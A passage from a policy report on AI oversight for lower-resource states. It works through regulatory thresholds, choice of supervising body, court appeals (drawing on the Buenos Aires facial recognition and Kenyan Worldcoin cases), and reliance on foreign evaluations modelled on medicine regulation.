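Only the combined rule leaves enough time for other duties. If the office's one technical specialist has to do half of each review, 30 reviews take 1,200 of that person's 1,600 hours. The 60 public-sector reviews would take 2,400, so the public-sector rule would fail even though the office has enough staff hours in total.

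The office could still keep track of the other 270 systems by listing all 300 on a register, which would take 600 hours a year at the earlier estimate of two hours per entry. The law could also let the office review any registered system after a serious complaint. Five such reviews would add 400 hours, half of them for the specialist. The office would then have 3,000 hours left for ordinary complaints, guidance and other work, but the specialist would have only 200.

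Some firms will try to stay below the 50,000-person threshold by dividing their customers among subsidiaries. California deals with a similar problem by counting affiliates' revenue together, and a headcount rule could count their customers together.

South Korea uses a simpler numerical threshold for foreign online products. According to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, a foreign AI company without a Korean office may have to appoint a local representative if it averages a million daily users in the country or has high revenue. A million users is about 2% of South Korea's population, and the same share of the invented country would be about 300,000. The rule gives officials someone to contact when something goes wrong, without requiring them to review anything.

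### Adopting another jurisdiction's designations

A state could also avoid making its own decisions about frontier models by writing its law to automatically cover any model the European Commission designates as a systemic risk. If the Commission designated 20 models in a year, the invented country's office would only have to read the decisions. Building its own case for each model, at 80 hours per case, would take 1,600 hours, the specialist's entire year.

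Copying another jurisdiction's list of designated models works better with some jurisdictions than others. California has no such list, because developers decide for themselves whether they meet the definition. A state following California would have to copy the definition and then work out which developers it covers.

The designations also reflect the other jurisdiction's concerns. California's law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. If fraudsters used a model to take $50 from each of 200,000 mobile-money accounts, the loss would be $10 million, or 1% of that amount. The fraud could still be among the worst AI incidents in the invented country's history, and the model responsible might be small, cheap and far below any compute threshold.

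Imported rules can change for reasons unrelated to the importing country. European banks welcomed the EU's decision to postpone its duties for high-risk AI systems (Clancy, 2026, *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act*). A country that had tied its own duties to the EU's timetable would have had to wait too, though its borrowers had no say in the decision.

A designation also doesn't guarantee that the importing state will receive the model's documentation. Schwab and colleagues cite an argument that providers can give European customers full documentation and other markets only the minimum, because writing two sets of documents costs little compared with building the model. They also cite a counterargument that the EU's code of practice requires safety measures in the model itself, which would remain wherever the model is used. Both could be true, in which case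 the importing state would get a somewhat safer model but might not get the documents to prove it.

The constitutional problem arises when a statute adopts the foreign list along with any later changes to it. If an official in Brussels added a model, a company in the invented country would acquire new duties, perhaps with criminal penalties, without any decision by its own parliament or government. Where the constitution reserves lawmaking to parliament, a court might well strike down the clause as an improper delegation. The company could also object that nobody heard its side, or that the list never appeared in the official gazette or in a language it was required to understand. Adopting the list as it stood on a fixed date avoids most of the delegation problem, but the list would soon be outdated.

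California's law contains a narrow but useful precedent for a middle course. A state office may recognise federal rules on reporting AI safety incidents if they are at least substantially equivalent to the state's own, and developers can then comply by following the federal rules. The office must withdraw recognition if the rules stop meeting that condition. The decision therefore stays with the local office, under conditions the legislature wrote. However, the arrangement operates within one federation and doesn't cover the designation of models, so it doesn't answer the constitutional question elsewhere.

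The invented country's law could similarly let a minister adopt a foreign designation by published order, after giving affected local firms a few weeks to respond. Each order would expire after two years unless renewed. If each order took ten hours, 20 designations would take 200 hours, mostly of a lawyer's time. The minister could also designate a model that no foreign authority had noticed, such as one used in a wave of mobile-money fraud.

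## Choosing which public body does the work

Once parliament has decided which systems a law covers, it has to assign the work to a public body. It can create a new AI regulator, add an AI unit to an existing regulator, rely on sector regulators with one body coordinating them, or set up an evaluation institute without enforcement powers.

### What each structure needs

The table compares these options for the invented country, under the law that requires 30 reviews a year. Those reviews, together with the law's register, complaints and guidance, are full-time work for about four officials. The staff figures include a second technical specialist so that testing doesn't stop when one leaves. All the staff figures and set-up times are rough estimates.

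| Structure | Minimum staff | Legal powers it needs | Time to first result | Independence from ministries that use AI | Signs of failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| New AI regulator | 10, of whom 5 handle cases | A new statute with powers to demand records, order changes and impose fines | 2 to 5 years | Good if its head has a fixed term, poor if it answers to a ministry that promotes AI | Posts still empty after two years, or filled with officials on loan |
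| Unit in an existing regulator | 5 | The host's powers, usually with an amendment for harms outside its field | 6 to 12 months, plus the time an amendment takes | The same as the host's | The host moves staff to other work, or the unit issues no decisions |
| Sector regulators with a coordinator | 3 in the coordinating body and one trained official in each regulator | Licensing powers in each sector, and a right for the coordinator to get information and replies | Under a year for guidance, 1 to 2 years for joint cases | Differs by sector | Referrals go unanswered, or no regulator accepts a case |
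| Evaluation institute | 6, plus computing | None, but it needs agreements that give it access | Under a year | Poor if a minister can block its reports | Firms refuse access, or nobody replies to its findings |

The new regulator would need a head and its own staff for finance, recruitment, computers and premises, which a unit inside an existing body can share with its host. The people in these five posts, half of the regulator's staff, would not handle cases, and at US$50,000 per employee they would cost US$250,000 a year. But the regulator would work only on AI, and a well-written statute could let it act in every sector. Recruitment can be slow, however. Kenya's data protection office took about four years to grow from ten employees to roughly a hundred.

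Ministries buy AI too, so the body that oversees AI has to be able to rule against them. A useful test is whether it could order the interior ministry to switch off a facial recognition system. A unit inside the technology ministry is unlikely to try. A data protection office might, if its commissioner has a fixed term and the law makes its orders binding on the state. The central bank may be the most independent regulator in the country, but it has no authority over the police. Leaving AI to sector regulators can therefore work well for lenders but leave police use of AI unsupervised.

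Unfilled posts are the easiest sign of failure to spot. A lack of decisions is harder to interpret because it could mean that every firm is complying, so the body should record an outcome for each review, even when it takes no action. Failed referrals are the hardest to see from outside. If a data protection office sends a complaint about a hospital tool to the health authority, both can count it as handled. Somebody has to log when each referral was sent, when the reply came and what happened to the system.

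### What twenty jurisdictions have chosen

Schwab and colleagues give the most detailed recent count of the bodies that governments use. In June and July 2026, the five researchers searched the laws, guidance, strategies and pending bills of twenty jurisdictions for provisions on general-purpose AI. They used AI models to help extract much of the material, checked it against the original texts, and consulted outside experts on each jurisdiction. Their count covers 101 documents, which name 144 public bodies.

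The sample does not represent poorer states well. Schwab and colleagues chose jurisdictions that host no frontier developer but matter as markets or rule-makers, and they also considered which languages the team could read. The twenty include Kenya, Nigeria and India, but not Rwanda, Indonesia or any country that the World Bank classes as low-income. They warn against generalising from the sample. They also recorded each body's formal powers without checking whether it had the staff or budget to use them, and they left out bodies not named in any document.

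Subject to those limits, only 31 of the 144 bodies were created for AI. Another 84 already existed and later received a formal AI mandate, and 29 deal with AI through older functions without one. By type, the largest groups are ministries and departments (53) and sector regulators (33). Another 15 are data protection authorities.

Only nine of the 144 bodies are dedicated AI regulators, and even that label is generous, because five of them (the British, Canadian, German, Indian and Australian institutes) cannot enforce anything. Of the 31 bodies created for AI, four have enforcement powers: the EU's AI Office, two Emirati bodies and Kenya's proposed commissioner, who exists only in a bill that a Senate committee has rejected. About 48% of all 144 bodies have such powers, including roughly 65 of the 113 older ones. A government that wants to be able to issue orders soon will usually find that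 power in an institution it already has.

Governments may have chosen older bodies because they were available, not because they do the job better, and the mapping doesn't measure results. It does show what sector regulators can do without a new statute. Four financial regulators' documents contain 15 of the 55 recommendations in the sample that have an enforcement body behind them. Israel's anti-money-laundering authority tells firms to file a report when generative AI or deepfakes raise suspicion. It kept its existing reporting channel but changed what firms have to look for, which partly solves the problem of AI failures not triggering old duties.

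The mapping also shows why sector regulators need a coordinator. Every duty to report a serious incident requires an organisation to report only on its own systems, and Schwab and colleagues found no body responsible for combining the reports. Suppose three lenders and a hospital in the invented country bought tools built on the same faulty model. The central bank would see three complaints about loans, and the health authority would see one about a missed alert. A coordinator could use the register to see that all four complaints involved the same supplier.

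### New bodies and late appointments

A new body can take years to open even with political support, as Rwanda's experience shows. According to the OECD, Rwanda's 2023 AI policy recommended setting up a Responsible AI Office within a year, inside the ICT ministry, to coordinate the policy. CoinGeek's *Rwanda pushes for safe and responsible AI development* reported that the ministry had set up a national AI office, but Chowdhury and Das found that the Responsible AI Office had still not opened in April 2026.

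The government then changed course. On 8 June, the Cabinet approved a National Artificial Intelligence Agency, which allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026) described as the country's first institution dedicated to AI. President Paul Kagame appointed three senior officials to it on 27 October, allAfrica reported. Those appointments came three and a half years after the policy.

The new agency might not become a regulator. Nkurunziza reports in *Rwanda's AI Ambition Takes Shape as Cabinet Approves New Agency* (2026) that the Cabinet wants it to accelerate AI development, innovation, adoption, investment and governance. The three officials will lead operations, delivery, and strategy and partnerships. An agency that has to increase AI use has a reason not to suspend a popular product, especially one that a ministry bought on its advice. Rwanda could limit this conflict by leaving enforcement to another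 body. It already has a Data Protection Office, which UNDP's *Assessment of Rwanda's Potential in AI and Innovation* (2026) lists among the guardians of data ethics and trust.

Indonesia's 2020 strategy called for an AI Ethics Council, but Chowdhury and Das reported in April 2026 that the council still did not exist. Ghana promised a Responsible AI Office in a strategy it launched in October 2023, but the Cabinet did not approve the strategy until February 2026, and the office did not exist in April either. Both countries wrote the strategy first and left the institution for later, so for years nobody was responsible for the work.

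Rich states can stall even earlier, when naming their authorities. EU members had until August 2025 to do this under the AI Act, but a March 2026 count included only eight of the 27. Chowdhury and Das say these eight had formally designated enforcement bodies, while Deasey-Weinstein says they had designated single points of contact. The difference matters because the contact point is only one of a state's authorities, and a government might have chosen the others without registering a contact point. Some of the remaining 19 have probably caught up since March.

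The delay is still striking because naming an authority costs far less than staffing it. Deasey-Weinstein puts the EU's allocation for implementing and enforcing the Act at roughly €1 billion, but funding alone could not determine which national body should do the job. A lower-resource state can avoid this delay by naming the body in the statute, while parliament is still debating that body's budget and powers.

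### Building on existing regulators

The Cayman Islands is leaning towards using existing regulators, but the government had not made a final decision when it last set out its position. Deasey-Weinstein, who sits on the government's digital taskforce, wants the financial regulator and the Ombudsman to oversee AI. The premier, André Ebanks, told parliament on 6 March that the government had not yet decided whether to amend existing laws or pass one AI Act, or how to coordinate the regulators (Cayman Islands Parliament, *Parliamentary Question No. 83*, 2026). He expected the taskforce's recommendations by the end of May and aimed to have a draft legal framework by the second quarter of 2027.

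The islands have meanwhile started with the government's own systems. A civil service policy, which was awaiting final approval in March, would require a joint review of an AI system's security, legality, data protection and risks before any department could buy, test or deploy it. The review would need no new regulator and would happen before the government spent its money. However, the civil service would be checking itself, and if a department ignored a negative review, a resident would still need to go to the Ombudsman or a court.

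Bermuda has started with a single sector, finance. Its financial regulator published a consultation paper on responsible AI in financial services on 14 August (Card 2026, *A look at the BMA's AI consultation paper*). This approach can cover a large share of the important AI systems in a small jurisdiction whose economy depends on finance, but it would help much less in a country whose main concerns are policing and welfare benefits.

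Brazil has a more ambitious plan. The AI bill that its Senate passed in December 2024 would have the national data protection authority, the ANPD, coordinate other regulators, which would keep supervising their own sectors. The ANPD would also act directly where no sector regulator exists. This would address two common weaknesses of sector supervision: no regulator has an overview of all sectors, and some systems fall outside every regulator's remit.

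None of this is law yet. The bill was still in the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house, on 5 November 2026 (Caldero, *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright*, 2026), so deputies can still change the ANPD's role. The authority's current powers are also unsettled. In June, a Senate committee approved a separate bill to clarify its powers to inspect data security and punish leaks (Senado Notícias, *CCT aprova projeto que amplia medidas de proteção de dados pessoais*, 2026). A coordinator whose powers over data leaks are disputed would struggle to persuade a central bank to follow its lead on AI.

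The bill is still pending, but an existing body, Brazil's National Council of Justice, adopted binding rules in 2025 for AI used by judges and court staff. Schwab and colleagues note that the rules require audits of impact assessments and a report within 72 hours when generative AI causes an adverse event. The council could act quickly because it administers the courts and already had authority over everyone who had to comply. That authority covers only the courts, so the rules don't protect borrowers or patients when lenders or hospitals use AI.

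### Evaluation without enforcement power

Many governments build the ability to test AI before they require anyone to pass a test. Of the 136 evaluation provisions that Schwab and colleagues counted, 23 set up institutes, trial schemes, toolkits and similar arrangements without requiring any particular test. Britain, Japan, Canada, Nigeria, Singapore and the EU have all followed this order for at least part of their work.

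An institute can often start without a new statute, and its testers can find out which requirements are realistic before parliament writes them into law. Officials also need to understand a system before they can judge a firm's explanation of it. Moses Mugisha makes this argument for Rwanda in allAfrica's *Rwanda's Skills-First Path to Ai Governance* (2026), noting that about 70% of the 2023 policy concerned skills. Skilled people are scarce there. Carl Mabuka, in an opinion article on allAfrica, recalls looking for someone in Kigali to adapt a language model to Kinyarwanda and finding two candidates, both booked for the year.

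But the step from testing to enforcement has mostly not happened. The EU's AI Office is the only evaluation body in the mapping that can act on its findings, and it is a weak precedent because legislation gave it enforcement powers directly. The British institute still has no statutory mandate after three years. Starting with testing may still lead to enforcement, since the mapping describes one moment and three years is not long for a legislature, as Brazil's bill shows. But a government can't expect an institute to gain powers simply because it does good work.

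Schwab and colleagues argue that institutes outside the EU lack authority more than ability, and that a government can attach consequences to their findings without waiting for an international agreement. This may be right for Britain or Japan, but an institute in the invented country would lack both authority and ability. It would have one experienced tester and no power to make a hospital hand over its records, and it could spend its first year asking for access.

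Testing can have some effect without formal enforcement powers. Japan's 2026 procurement guideline requires checks before government bodies start using a generative AI system, and again after a major model update. Suppliers comply because they want the contract. An expert told the researchers that Chile's consumer agency had recommended more openness about AI, and that chatbots on commercial sites now identify themselves despite the industry's initial resistance. But disclosure is a small change for a shop, and a lender is less likely to follow an institute's advice to give up a profitable credit scorer.

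In a lower-resource state, a separate institute's findings are likely to lead to no action unless a body with legal powers has to respond to them. The law or a written agreement can require the central bank, for example, to answer a finding within 60 days and to publish its reasons if it takes no action. Employing the testers inside a regulator is even simpler, because they can use its powers to get records and their colleagues can issue orders.

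### A decision rule for the invented country

To choose among the structures, a ministry can identify the systems that most need review and check which existing body could order each one to stop. Where such a body exists and is independent of the system's user, it should keep that power. Where none exists, parliament should first try to extend an existing regulator's powers. A new regulator makes sense only if, even with those extended powers, nobody could stop most of the systems, and the treasury has committed several years of funding. The scarce technical staff should work in one place, preferably the body best able to rule against a ministry.

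Suppose the invented country's 30 priority systems divide as follows.

| Systems | Number | Who can stop them now | Who should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lenders' credit scorers | 12 | Central bank | Central bank |
| Hospital tools | 8 | Health authority, which answers to the minister who runs the public hospitals | Health authority, with the data protection office able to step in |
| Police and benefits systems | 7 | Data protection office, but only for misuse of personal data | Data protection office, with wider powers |
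| Other private systems | 3 | Data protection office, but only for misuse of personal data | Data protection office, with wider powers |

Twenty of the 30 already have a regulator with the power to act, so creating a new one isn't justified. The country should put its AI unit in the data protection office and make that office the coordinator. Parliament would need to pass one amendment to cover harms that involve no misuse of personal data. The amendment should also state that the office's orders bind ministries and that no minister can dismiss the commissioner over a decision.

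Sharing the reviews saves some time. Each review takes 80 hours, half of them technical. If the central bank and the health authority did the non-technical half for their 20 systems, they would save the data protection office 800 hours, or about half of one official's working year. If the office spent ten hours per system on meetings and shared files, the net saving would be 600 hours.

None of this helps the technical specialist, who would still have only 200 hours a year to spare. Questions from the two regulators would soon fill those hours. The office should therefore give its next AI post to a second specialist, even if that means leaving a legal or administrative post empty. A second specialist would cost far less than the five support posts a new regulator would need.

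The arrangement also needs a way to deal with a regulator that ignores referrals. The amendment could let the data protection office take over any referral that the health authority or central bank leaves unanswered for 90 days. If either regulator let a third of its referrals lapse over a year, parliament would have grounds to move all of that regulator's AI cases to the office, along with the money to handle them. The central bank may object to another body deciding a case about a bank it supervises, but it can prevent this by replying on time.

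## Designing appeals and judicial review that courts can handle

Some lenders and ministries will go to court when regulators in the invented country order them to stop using AI systems. People harmed by AI systems may sue too, often because a regulator did nothing. People planning AI oversight often give these disputes little thought. Kenya's AI bill, for example, left appeals to regulations that a minister would write later.

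### What goes wrong when courts are not ready

Leaving disputes to the courts assumes that judges can weigh technical evidence. A judge who can't may side with the more confident expert, or avoid the technical question by deciding the case on a procedural point.

It also assumes that hearings come soon enough to matter. Suppose the invented country's central bank orders a lender to stop using a credit scorer that scores 50,000 people a year, and the law suspends the order until the court rules. If the case takes 20 months, the lender can score about 83,000 more people before the ruling.

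The regulator must also be able to defend its decision. If it kept no record of which loan files it tested, or never gave the lender a chance to reply, a court may cancel the order even if the scorer does discriminate. The regulator would then have to repeat an 80-hour review. After a few such defeats, officials may prefer to issue advice rather than orders.

Finally, somebody has to pay for the case, and a borrower who has lost a US$200 loan is unlikely to hire a lawyer to find out why. If only firms can afford to sue, courts will correct orders that are too harsh but rarely hear cases where the regulator should have acted and didn't, which would give a cautious official a legal reason to do nothing.

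### How a court investigated facial recognition in Buenos Aires

In April 2019, Buenos Aires began using facial recognition on street cameras to find fugitives. The software compared passers-by with photographs from the national identity registry. The police could search only for people on a national wanted list or named in a court order.

The trial judgment, Juzgado de 1ra Instancia en lo Contencioso Administrativo y Tributario Nº 4's *Observatorio de Derecho Informatico Argentino* (2022), describes how little supervision there was. The city's security ministry had 30 days to arrange an audit agreement with the ombudsman, but the two signed it almost eleven months after the launch. A month later, the city suspended the system because of the pandemic. The city legislature was supposed to form a supervisory committee, but had not done so more than a year after the law creating the committee.

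The ombudsman found that police had detained the wrong people, mostly because the wanted list contained incorrect identity numbers. *Reconocimiento facial* (Brodersen, 2025) reports that Guillermo Ibarrola spent almost a week in detention in 2019 because he had the same name as a fugitive.

ODIA, a digital rights group, sued the city of Buenos Aires in 2020 over its facial recognition system. The human rights organisation CELS and two residents later joined the case. They used an *amparo*, a fast and free procedure for protecting constitutional rights. The city objected that the system had not affected the claimants more than anyone else, but the court held that any resident could bring such a claim. Future of Privacy Forum's *Judge declares Buenos Aires’ Fugitive Facial Recognition System Unconstitutional* calls the ruling one of very few known decisions to treat privacy as a collective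 right. Collective claims matter for surveillance because people rarely know that a camera has scanned them.

The first judge, Roberto Gallardo, began by writing to public bodies. The keeper of the wanted list replied that the list held between about 35,000 and 40,000 names, and the identity registry said the city had requested biometric data about 9.9 million times. Before any expert had examined the software, the judge could see that the gap between these numbers needed explaining.

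On 11 April 2022, Gallardo suspended the system and ordered the Airport Security Police, a national force, to seize its data and answer a list of questions. One officer did the work, with two technical observers from the city police, and reported in just under three months.

The officer found 40,689 records in the search engine, including 8,045 identity numbers, about a fifth of the total, that were not on the wanted list. A second file, used to update the system, contained 7,414 such numbers. The court added the two figures and concluded that the city had loaded 15,459 people into the system with no legal basis. Some people may have been counted twice, so the number could be as low as 8,045. A few may also have been on the wanted list earlier, because it changes daily.

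The 9.9 million requests are harder to interpret because they covered more than 7 million people, far more than the search engine held, and because the city's agreement with the registry also allowed requests for other criminal investigations.

Several other findings required no expertise in AI. The security minister had said the system was off from April 2020, but the logs showed occasional use until December. Somebody had manually deleted 356 personal records, so nobody could check why the police had searched for those people. When the city destroyed the registry's data, its agreement with the registry required a record signed in the presence of a registry official (Ministerio Público Fiscal, 2023).

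The examination did not measure how accurately the software matched faces. The claimants had divided 1,648 people brought before the courts by 3,059 alerts and concluded that the system was right 54% of the time. But the count of people ran until the end of October 2019, while the count of alerts stopped in mid-August. The city said there had been no false matches since September 2019. The court could rule without deciding how accurate the software was, because the police had no right to search for people outside the list.

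### What happened after the suspension

Reviewing a police system in this way can expose a judge to political attack. In La Nación's *Por un fallo judicial suspendieron el sistema de reconocimiento facial* (2022), the security minister accused Judge Gallardo of wanting criminals to go free. That July, the city's highest court removed Gallardo from the case at the city's request and accepted the city's appeal against the suspension, according to La Nación's *Reconocimiento facial* (2022).

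The technical report remained in the file, and a new judge, Elena Liberatori, relied on it. On 7 September 2022, she ruled that the city had introduced the system unconstitutionally, and annulled every action the ministry had taken with it that lacked a verifiable court order. The city could restart the system only once the legislative committee existed and both the committee and the ombudsman were doing their jobs.

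An appeal court upheld these orders in April 2023 and added two conditions. Before any restart, the oversight bodies must test whether the software affects groups of people differently, and the city must explain the system to residents who ask through neighbourhood security forums. The court declined to ban the technology outright because the safeguards in the law had never been tried. Costa, in *Sistema de Reconocimiento Facial de Prófugos*, criticises the court for not examining how the city bought the software or the secrecy surrounding it.

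The system was still off in August 2026, according to Amnistía Internacional (2026), but the city had bought more cameras and refused to say where they were. The ruling has not stopped other parts of Argentina from using facial recognition. Brodersen reports six active schemes in the country, up from four in 2021, with more coming in Santa Fe, Mendoza and Quilmes.

The Buenos Aires case is encouraging for a state with few auditors, because a judge can order a public body to open its databases, and one competent examiner can then learn a great deal without seeing the software's code. *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) counts fewer than twenty published independent audits and assessments of deployed systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean, and South and Southeast Asia in a decade, including the Buenos Aires examination. It also reports that Amnesty International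 could not complete an audit of a government data-matching system in the Indian state of Telangana for lack of access.

However, Gallardo's order suspended a system the city said it had already switched off. A court might find it harder to stop one the police were using every day.

### Kenya's rulings on digital identity and Worldcoin

The Kenyan cases required less technical evidence. In 2021, the High Court considered the Huduma card, a government digital identity scheme. According to the applicants' account in a later High Court judgment, *Republic v Tools for Humanity Corporation (US) & 8 others* (2025), the court found that the state had illegally failed to assess the risks to people's data before introducing the card. The Huduma case began in 2020, the year the data protection office opened, and the commissioner took part only as an interested party.

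The 2025 case was about Worldcoin, a cryptocurrency project that gave Kenyans tokens worth about US$50 for letting a device called the Orb scan their faces and irises. The court found that in June 2022 the data protection office had told the companies involved to restrict their data processing, and that they had refused. The office cancelled their registrations in September 2023 and the next day found two of them liable for breaching people's privacy. According to CIPIT, a research centre at Strathmore University, Worldcoin ignored that finding.

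Five civil society groups had applied to the High Court in August 2023. The companies argued that the groups should have complained to the data protection office first. The court disagreed, because only people whose own data is at stake can complain to that office under the law. Late in the case, the companies also objected to how the groups had delivered the court papers. The court rejected this too, because the companies' Kenyan lawyers had taken part from the beginning without objecting.

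On 5 May 2025, the court ruled that the companies had broken the law. Some had not registered, they had not done a proper impact assessment, and people had not freely consented because the tokens were an inducement. The judge could establish most of this from documents without testing the Orb. The lesson for legislators is that an ordinary court can much more easily enforce a duty to register or file an assessment than a duty to make a system "fair".

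The court prohibited further collection on these terms and gave the companies seven days to erase the data under the commissioner's supervision. It then closed its file, although the applicants had asked for orders that would have kept it involved. The commissioner's staff therefore had to check that the companies had erased every copy, including any on servers in South Africa, where CIPIT says Worldcoin stored the data.

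The Worldcoin case in Kenya's High Court took 20 months. Kenyans.co.ke's *High Court Declares Worldcoin’s Activities Illegal, Orders Biometric Data Deletion* reports that the government had halted the biometric scanning in 2023, days after large crowds gathered in Nairobi. The delay therefore did less damage than it might have. But in June 2024, when the High Court had still not ruled, Worldcoin's developer announced that it would resume operations after prosecutors closed their case.

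Kenyan judges have a heavy workload, which may explain part of the delay. Kenya Law's *High Court* page lists 19,159 judgments for 2025.

Parallel cases can cause further delay. When the data protection office went to court to secure the Worldcoin data, the companies objected that the civil society groups' case already covered the matter, according to a ruling published by Kenya Law (2024). A law can prevent this argument by letting the court hear such cases together and protect the evidence in the meantime.

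### How closely a court should examine a decision

The case for strong review is that regulators can be captured or act arbitrarily. An official might suspend a lender because its owner supports the opposition, or approve a hospital tool because the minister bought it. Courts also shouldn't simply trust what officials tell them. In Buenos Aires, if the court had taken the minister's word, it would have believed that the system was off from April 2020.

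Restrained judicial review protects a small regulator from firms with far more money. A multinational can challenge every step of a decision, while the invented country's office may have one lawyer, who also writes its guidelines. Even objections that fail, like those in the Worldcoin case, take up a lawyer's time.

Both concerns are reasonable, but they apply to different disputes. The law can require courts to examine most closely a public body's claims about its own system, and any decision by a regulator that answers to the body using the system. When a private firm challenges an independent regulator, the court can decide the legal questions itself but defer to the regulator's technical findings if the regulator has kept records explaining what it tested, which data it used and how it answered the firm's objections.

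The workload depends most on the choice between judicial review and a merits appeal, in which a court or tribunal may replace the regulator's decision with its own. The table sets out this choice and five others.

| Choice | Option that needs less capacity | Option that needs more | What the second option requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of challenge | Judicial review | Merits appeal | People able to decide what the regulator should have done |
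| Technical findings | Deference to a well-documented finding | Fresh examination | New tests, and regulator staff to explain the old ones |
| Where cases go | Two or three named judges in the general court | Specialist tribunal | Members, clerks and a steady supply of cases |
| Effect on the order | In force unless a judge suspends it | Automatic suspension | Final rulings within weeks |
| Expert evidence | One expert appointed by the court | An expert for each side | Claimants who can pay, and a judge able to choose between experts |
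| Deadlines for the regulator | A late decision stays valid | A late decision is void | Enough staff for a sudden rush of complaints |

Suppose firms contest three of the invented country's 30 reviews each year. If judicial review takes 40 hours of the technical specialist's time per case, three cases take 120 of the specialist's 200 spare hours. A merits appeal with fresh tests might take 150 hours, or 450 for three, which is 250 more than the specialist has to spare. The office would then have to drop about six of its 30 reviews, since each takes 40 hours of the specialist's time. These hours are assumptions, but retesting a system will nearly always take longer than explaining the original test.

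The country should therefore use judicial review for most orders. A merits appeal makes more sense for the size of a fine, because a judge can compare it with the firm's revenue and the harm done without retesting anything. The law should also stop firms from using technical evidence in court that they withheld from the regulator. Otherwise, a lender could refuse to give the regulator its loan records, then show the court only the ones that help its case.

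A specialist tribunal would be poor value for three cases a year. Three members and two clerks at US$50,000 each would cost US$250,000 a year, or about US$83,000 per case, and the members would get little practice. Sending the cases to two or three named judges costs almost nothing and lets those judges gain experience. This arrangement needs at least two judges because one may move to another court or, as in Buenos Aires, have to leave a case.

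A stop order should take effect immediately, but the firm should be able to ask a judge to suspend the order and get an answer within, say, 14 days, because a mistaken order could ruin a small lender before the full hearing. The firm can wait to pay a fine until the case ends, since late payment does little harm. People challenging a system that a regulator has allowed should also be able to ask a judge to suspend the system temporarily.

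Claimants will also need help with costs. The amparo in Buenos Aires was free, and the Kenyan court made each side pay its own costs, so neither group of claimants had to pay the other side's lawyers. The invented country could adopt the Kenyan approach for all public-interest cases and let organisations sue on behalf of people who don't know that a system has affected them.

### Finding an expert for the court

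In a small country, most people who can test a credit-scoring system may already work for a bank or a software supplier. The court could keep a short list of university statisticians, foreign specialists and forensic examiners from other public bodies, each of whom would declare any recent clients. A small public fund should pay them, since a claimant usually can't.

The judge should write the questions for the expert, as Gallardo did, and can ask both sides to suggest some. A judge can check the answer to "How many people in this database are not on the permitted list?", whereas "Is the system safe?" would mostly produce the expert's opinion.

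Buenos Aires is a weaker model for choosing observers. Both observers came from the city police, which had used the system, and the claimants had no observer. The findings are more credible because they went against the city, but claimants would have had good reason to distrust a report that cleared the city. Each side should have an observer. The judge can protect sensitive data by letting lawyers inspect it at the courthouse, as the claimants' lawyers did in April 2022.

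### Deadlines that a small office can meet

A deadline protects people from a regulator that never decides, but meeting it takes staff. Kenya's data protection office, which receives about 2,000 complaints a year, has 90 days to conclude each one.

Suppose the invented country had the same limit, and a mobile lender's new credit-scoring system prompted 300 complaints in one week. At eight hours each, the complaints would take 2,400 hours. The four AI officials have only 1,600 working hours in three months, so they could finish only 200 complaints even if they did nothing else.

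If a late decision were void, the other 100 people would lose their protection because the office was busy. The lender could also benefit from answering letters slowly. A better rule would keep late decisions valid, pause the deadline while a firm withholds documents, and let a complainant ask a judge to set a new date. The office should also be able to handle complaints about the same system in a single investigation.

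Firms should have a deadline too, perhaps 30 days to challenge an order. That would let the office move on to other work while giving a small firm time to find a lawyer.

### What training judges need

Kenya's data protection commissioner gave the keynote speech on technology and the law at the judges' annual colloquium in August 2025, according to the *Data Bulletin* (2025), the newsletter of the commissioner's office (ODPC). The commissioner urged judges to keep preparing for technological change. Such a speech can draw attention to the law, but judges need practice to learn how to question a test report.

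Relying on the regulator to teach judges is also a problem. The commissioner had been a respondent in the Worldcoin case, decided three months earlier, and will appear before some of the same judges again. The judiciary would do better to run the training itself, with speakers who have represented regulators, firms and claimants.

A useful course for judges could take a day or two and use reports from real cases. One exercise could start with cameras that scan 500,000 people a day, ten of whom are wanted. If the software wrongly flags one innocent person in a thousand, it will produce about 500 false alerts and at most ten correct ones. The supplier could truthfully advertise an error rate of 0.1%, although about 98% of the alerts would be wrong. A judge who has done this exercise will know to ask how many of the people the police stopped were wanted.

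## Using evaluations carried out elsewhere

The invented country's only technical specialist has little time left after the priority reviews and can't find out whether a frontier model helps people make weapons. Drug regulators in small countries have long had a similar problem, since they can't assess every new medicine from scratch. Many practise reliance, in which a regulator uses another authority's assessment in reaching its own decision and stays responsible for that decision.

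### How reliance works for medicines

The World Health Organization (WHO) designed one such arrangement for medicines that a large authority, such as the European Medicines Agency (EMA), has already approved. Under WHO's *Collaborative procedure in the assessment and accelerated national registration of pharmaceutical products* (2018), the manufacturer sends the small authority data on the medicine and the large authority's full assessment and inspection reports. The manufacturer also declares that the medicine has the same formulation, factories, specifications and essential instructions as the approved version. The brand name may differ, but a medicine also made in a factory that the large authority never approved is not eligible for the procedure.

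The small authority then concentrates on what differs in its own country. A tablet that keeps well in Sweden may spoil in a hotter climate, so officials may need to review how long it stays stable. They also read the label and the plan for managing risks. WHO advises them not to retest samples before approval and to adopt the large authority's findings on most other points. They should decide within 90 days.

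Authorities that rely on a foreign regulator's assessment can still refuse to approve a medicine. WHO (2020) describes the relying authority as "independent, responsible and accountable" for its decisions, so a health minister can't blame the EMA if a medicine proves unsuitable for local patients. WHO's *Good reliance practices in the regulation of medical products* (2021) presents reliance partly as a way to free staff for work that nobody abroad can do for them, such as checking medicines already on sale.

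Reliance seems to save time. *Accelerating Global Access for Indication Extension Through Regulatory Reliance Pilot* describes a trial in which using reliance to approve a new use of a cancer medicine took three months less on average, a cut of 38%. Reliance is harder to use for changes to medicines already on the market. In *Reliance into Action*, Colmagne Poulard, Ausborn and colleagues (2025) surveyed 42 drug companies about 70 countries. The companies had used EMA assessments to get new medicines approved in 26 of the countries, but manufacturing changes in only 16. *Unleashing the Power of Reliance for Post-Approval Changes* describes a separate pilot with 48 authorities, which aimed to approve a change in 6.5 months instead of 2.5 years.

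People in the field disagree about how much of another regulator's assessment a small authority needs to see. WHO thinks public versions of assessment reports normally lack the detail a regulator needs, and the cancer pilot found that sharing the EMA's complete report was crucial to trust. Colmagne Poulard and colleagues think the EMA's public report, its approval letter and a certificate for the factory are a good basis. Most of them work for drug companies, which have an interest in sharing less, though some are EMA staff. Over half the companies they surveyed named unredacted reports as an obstacle.

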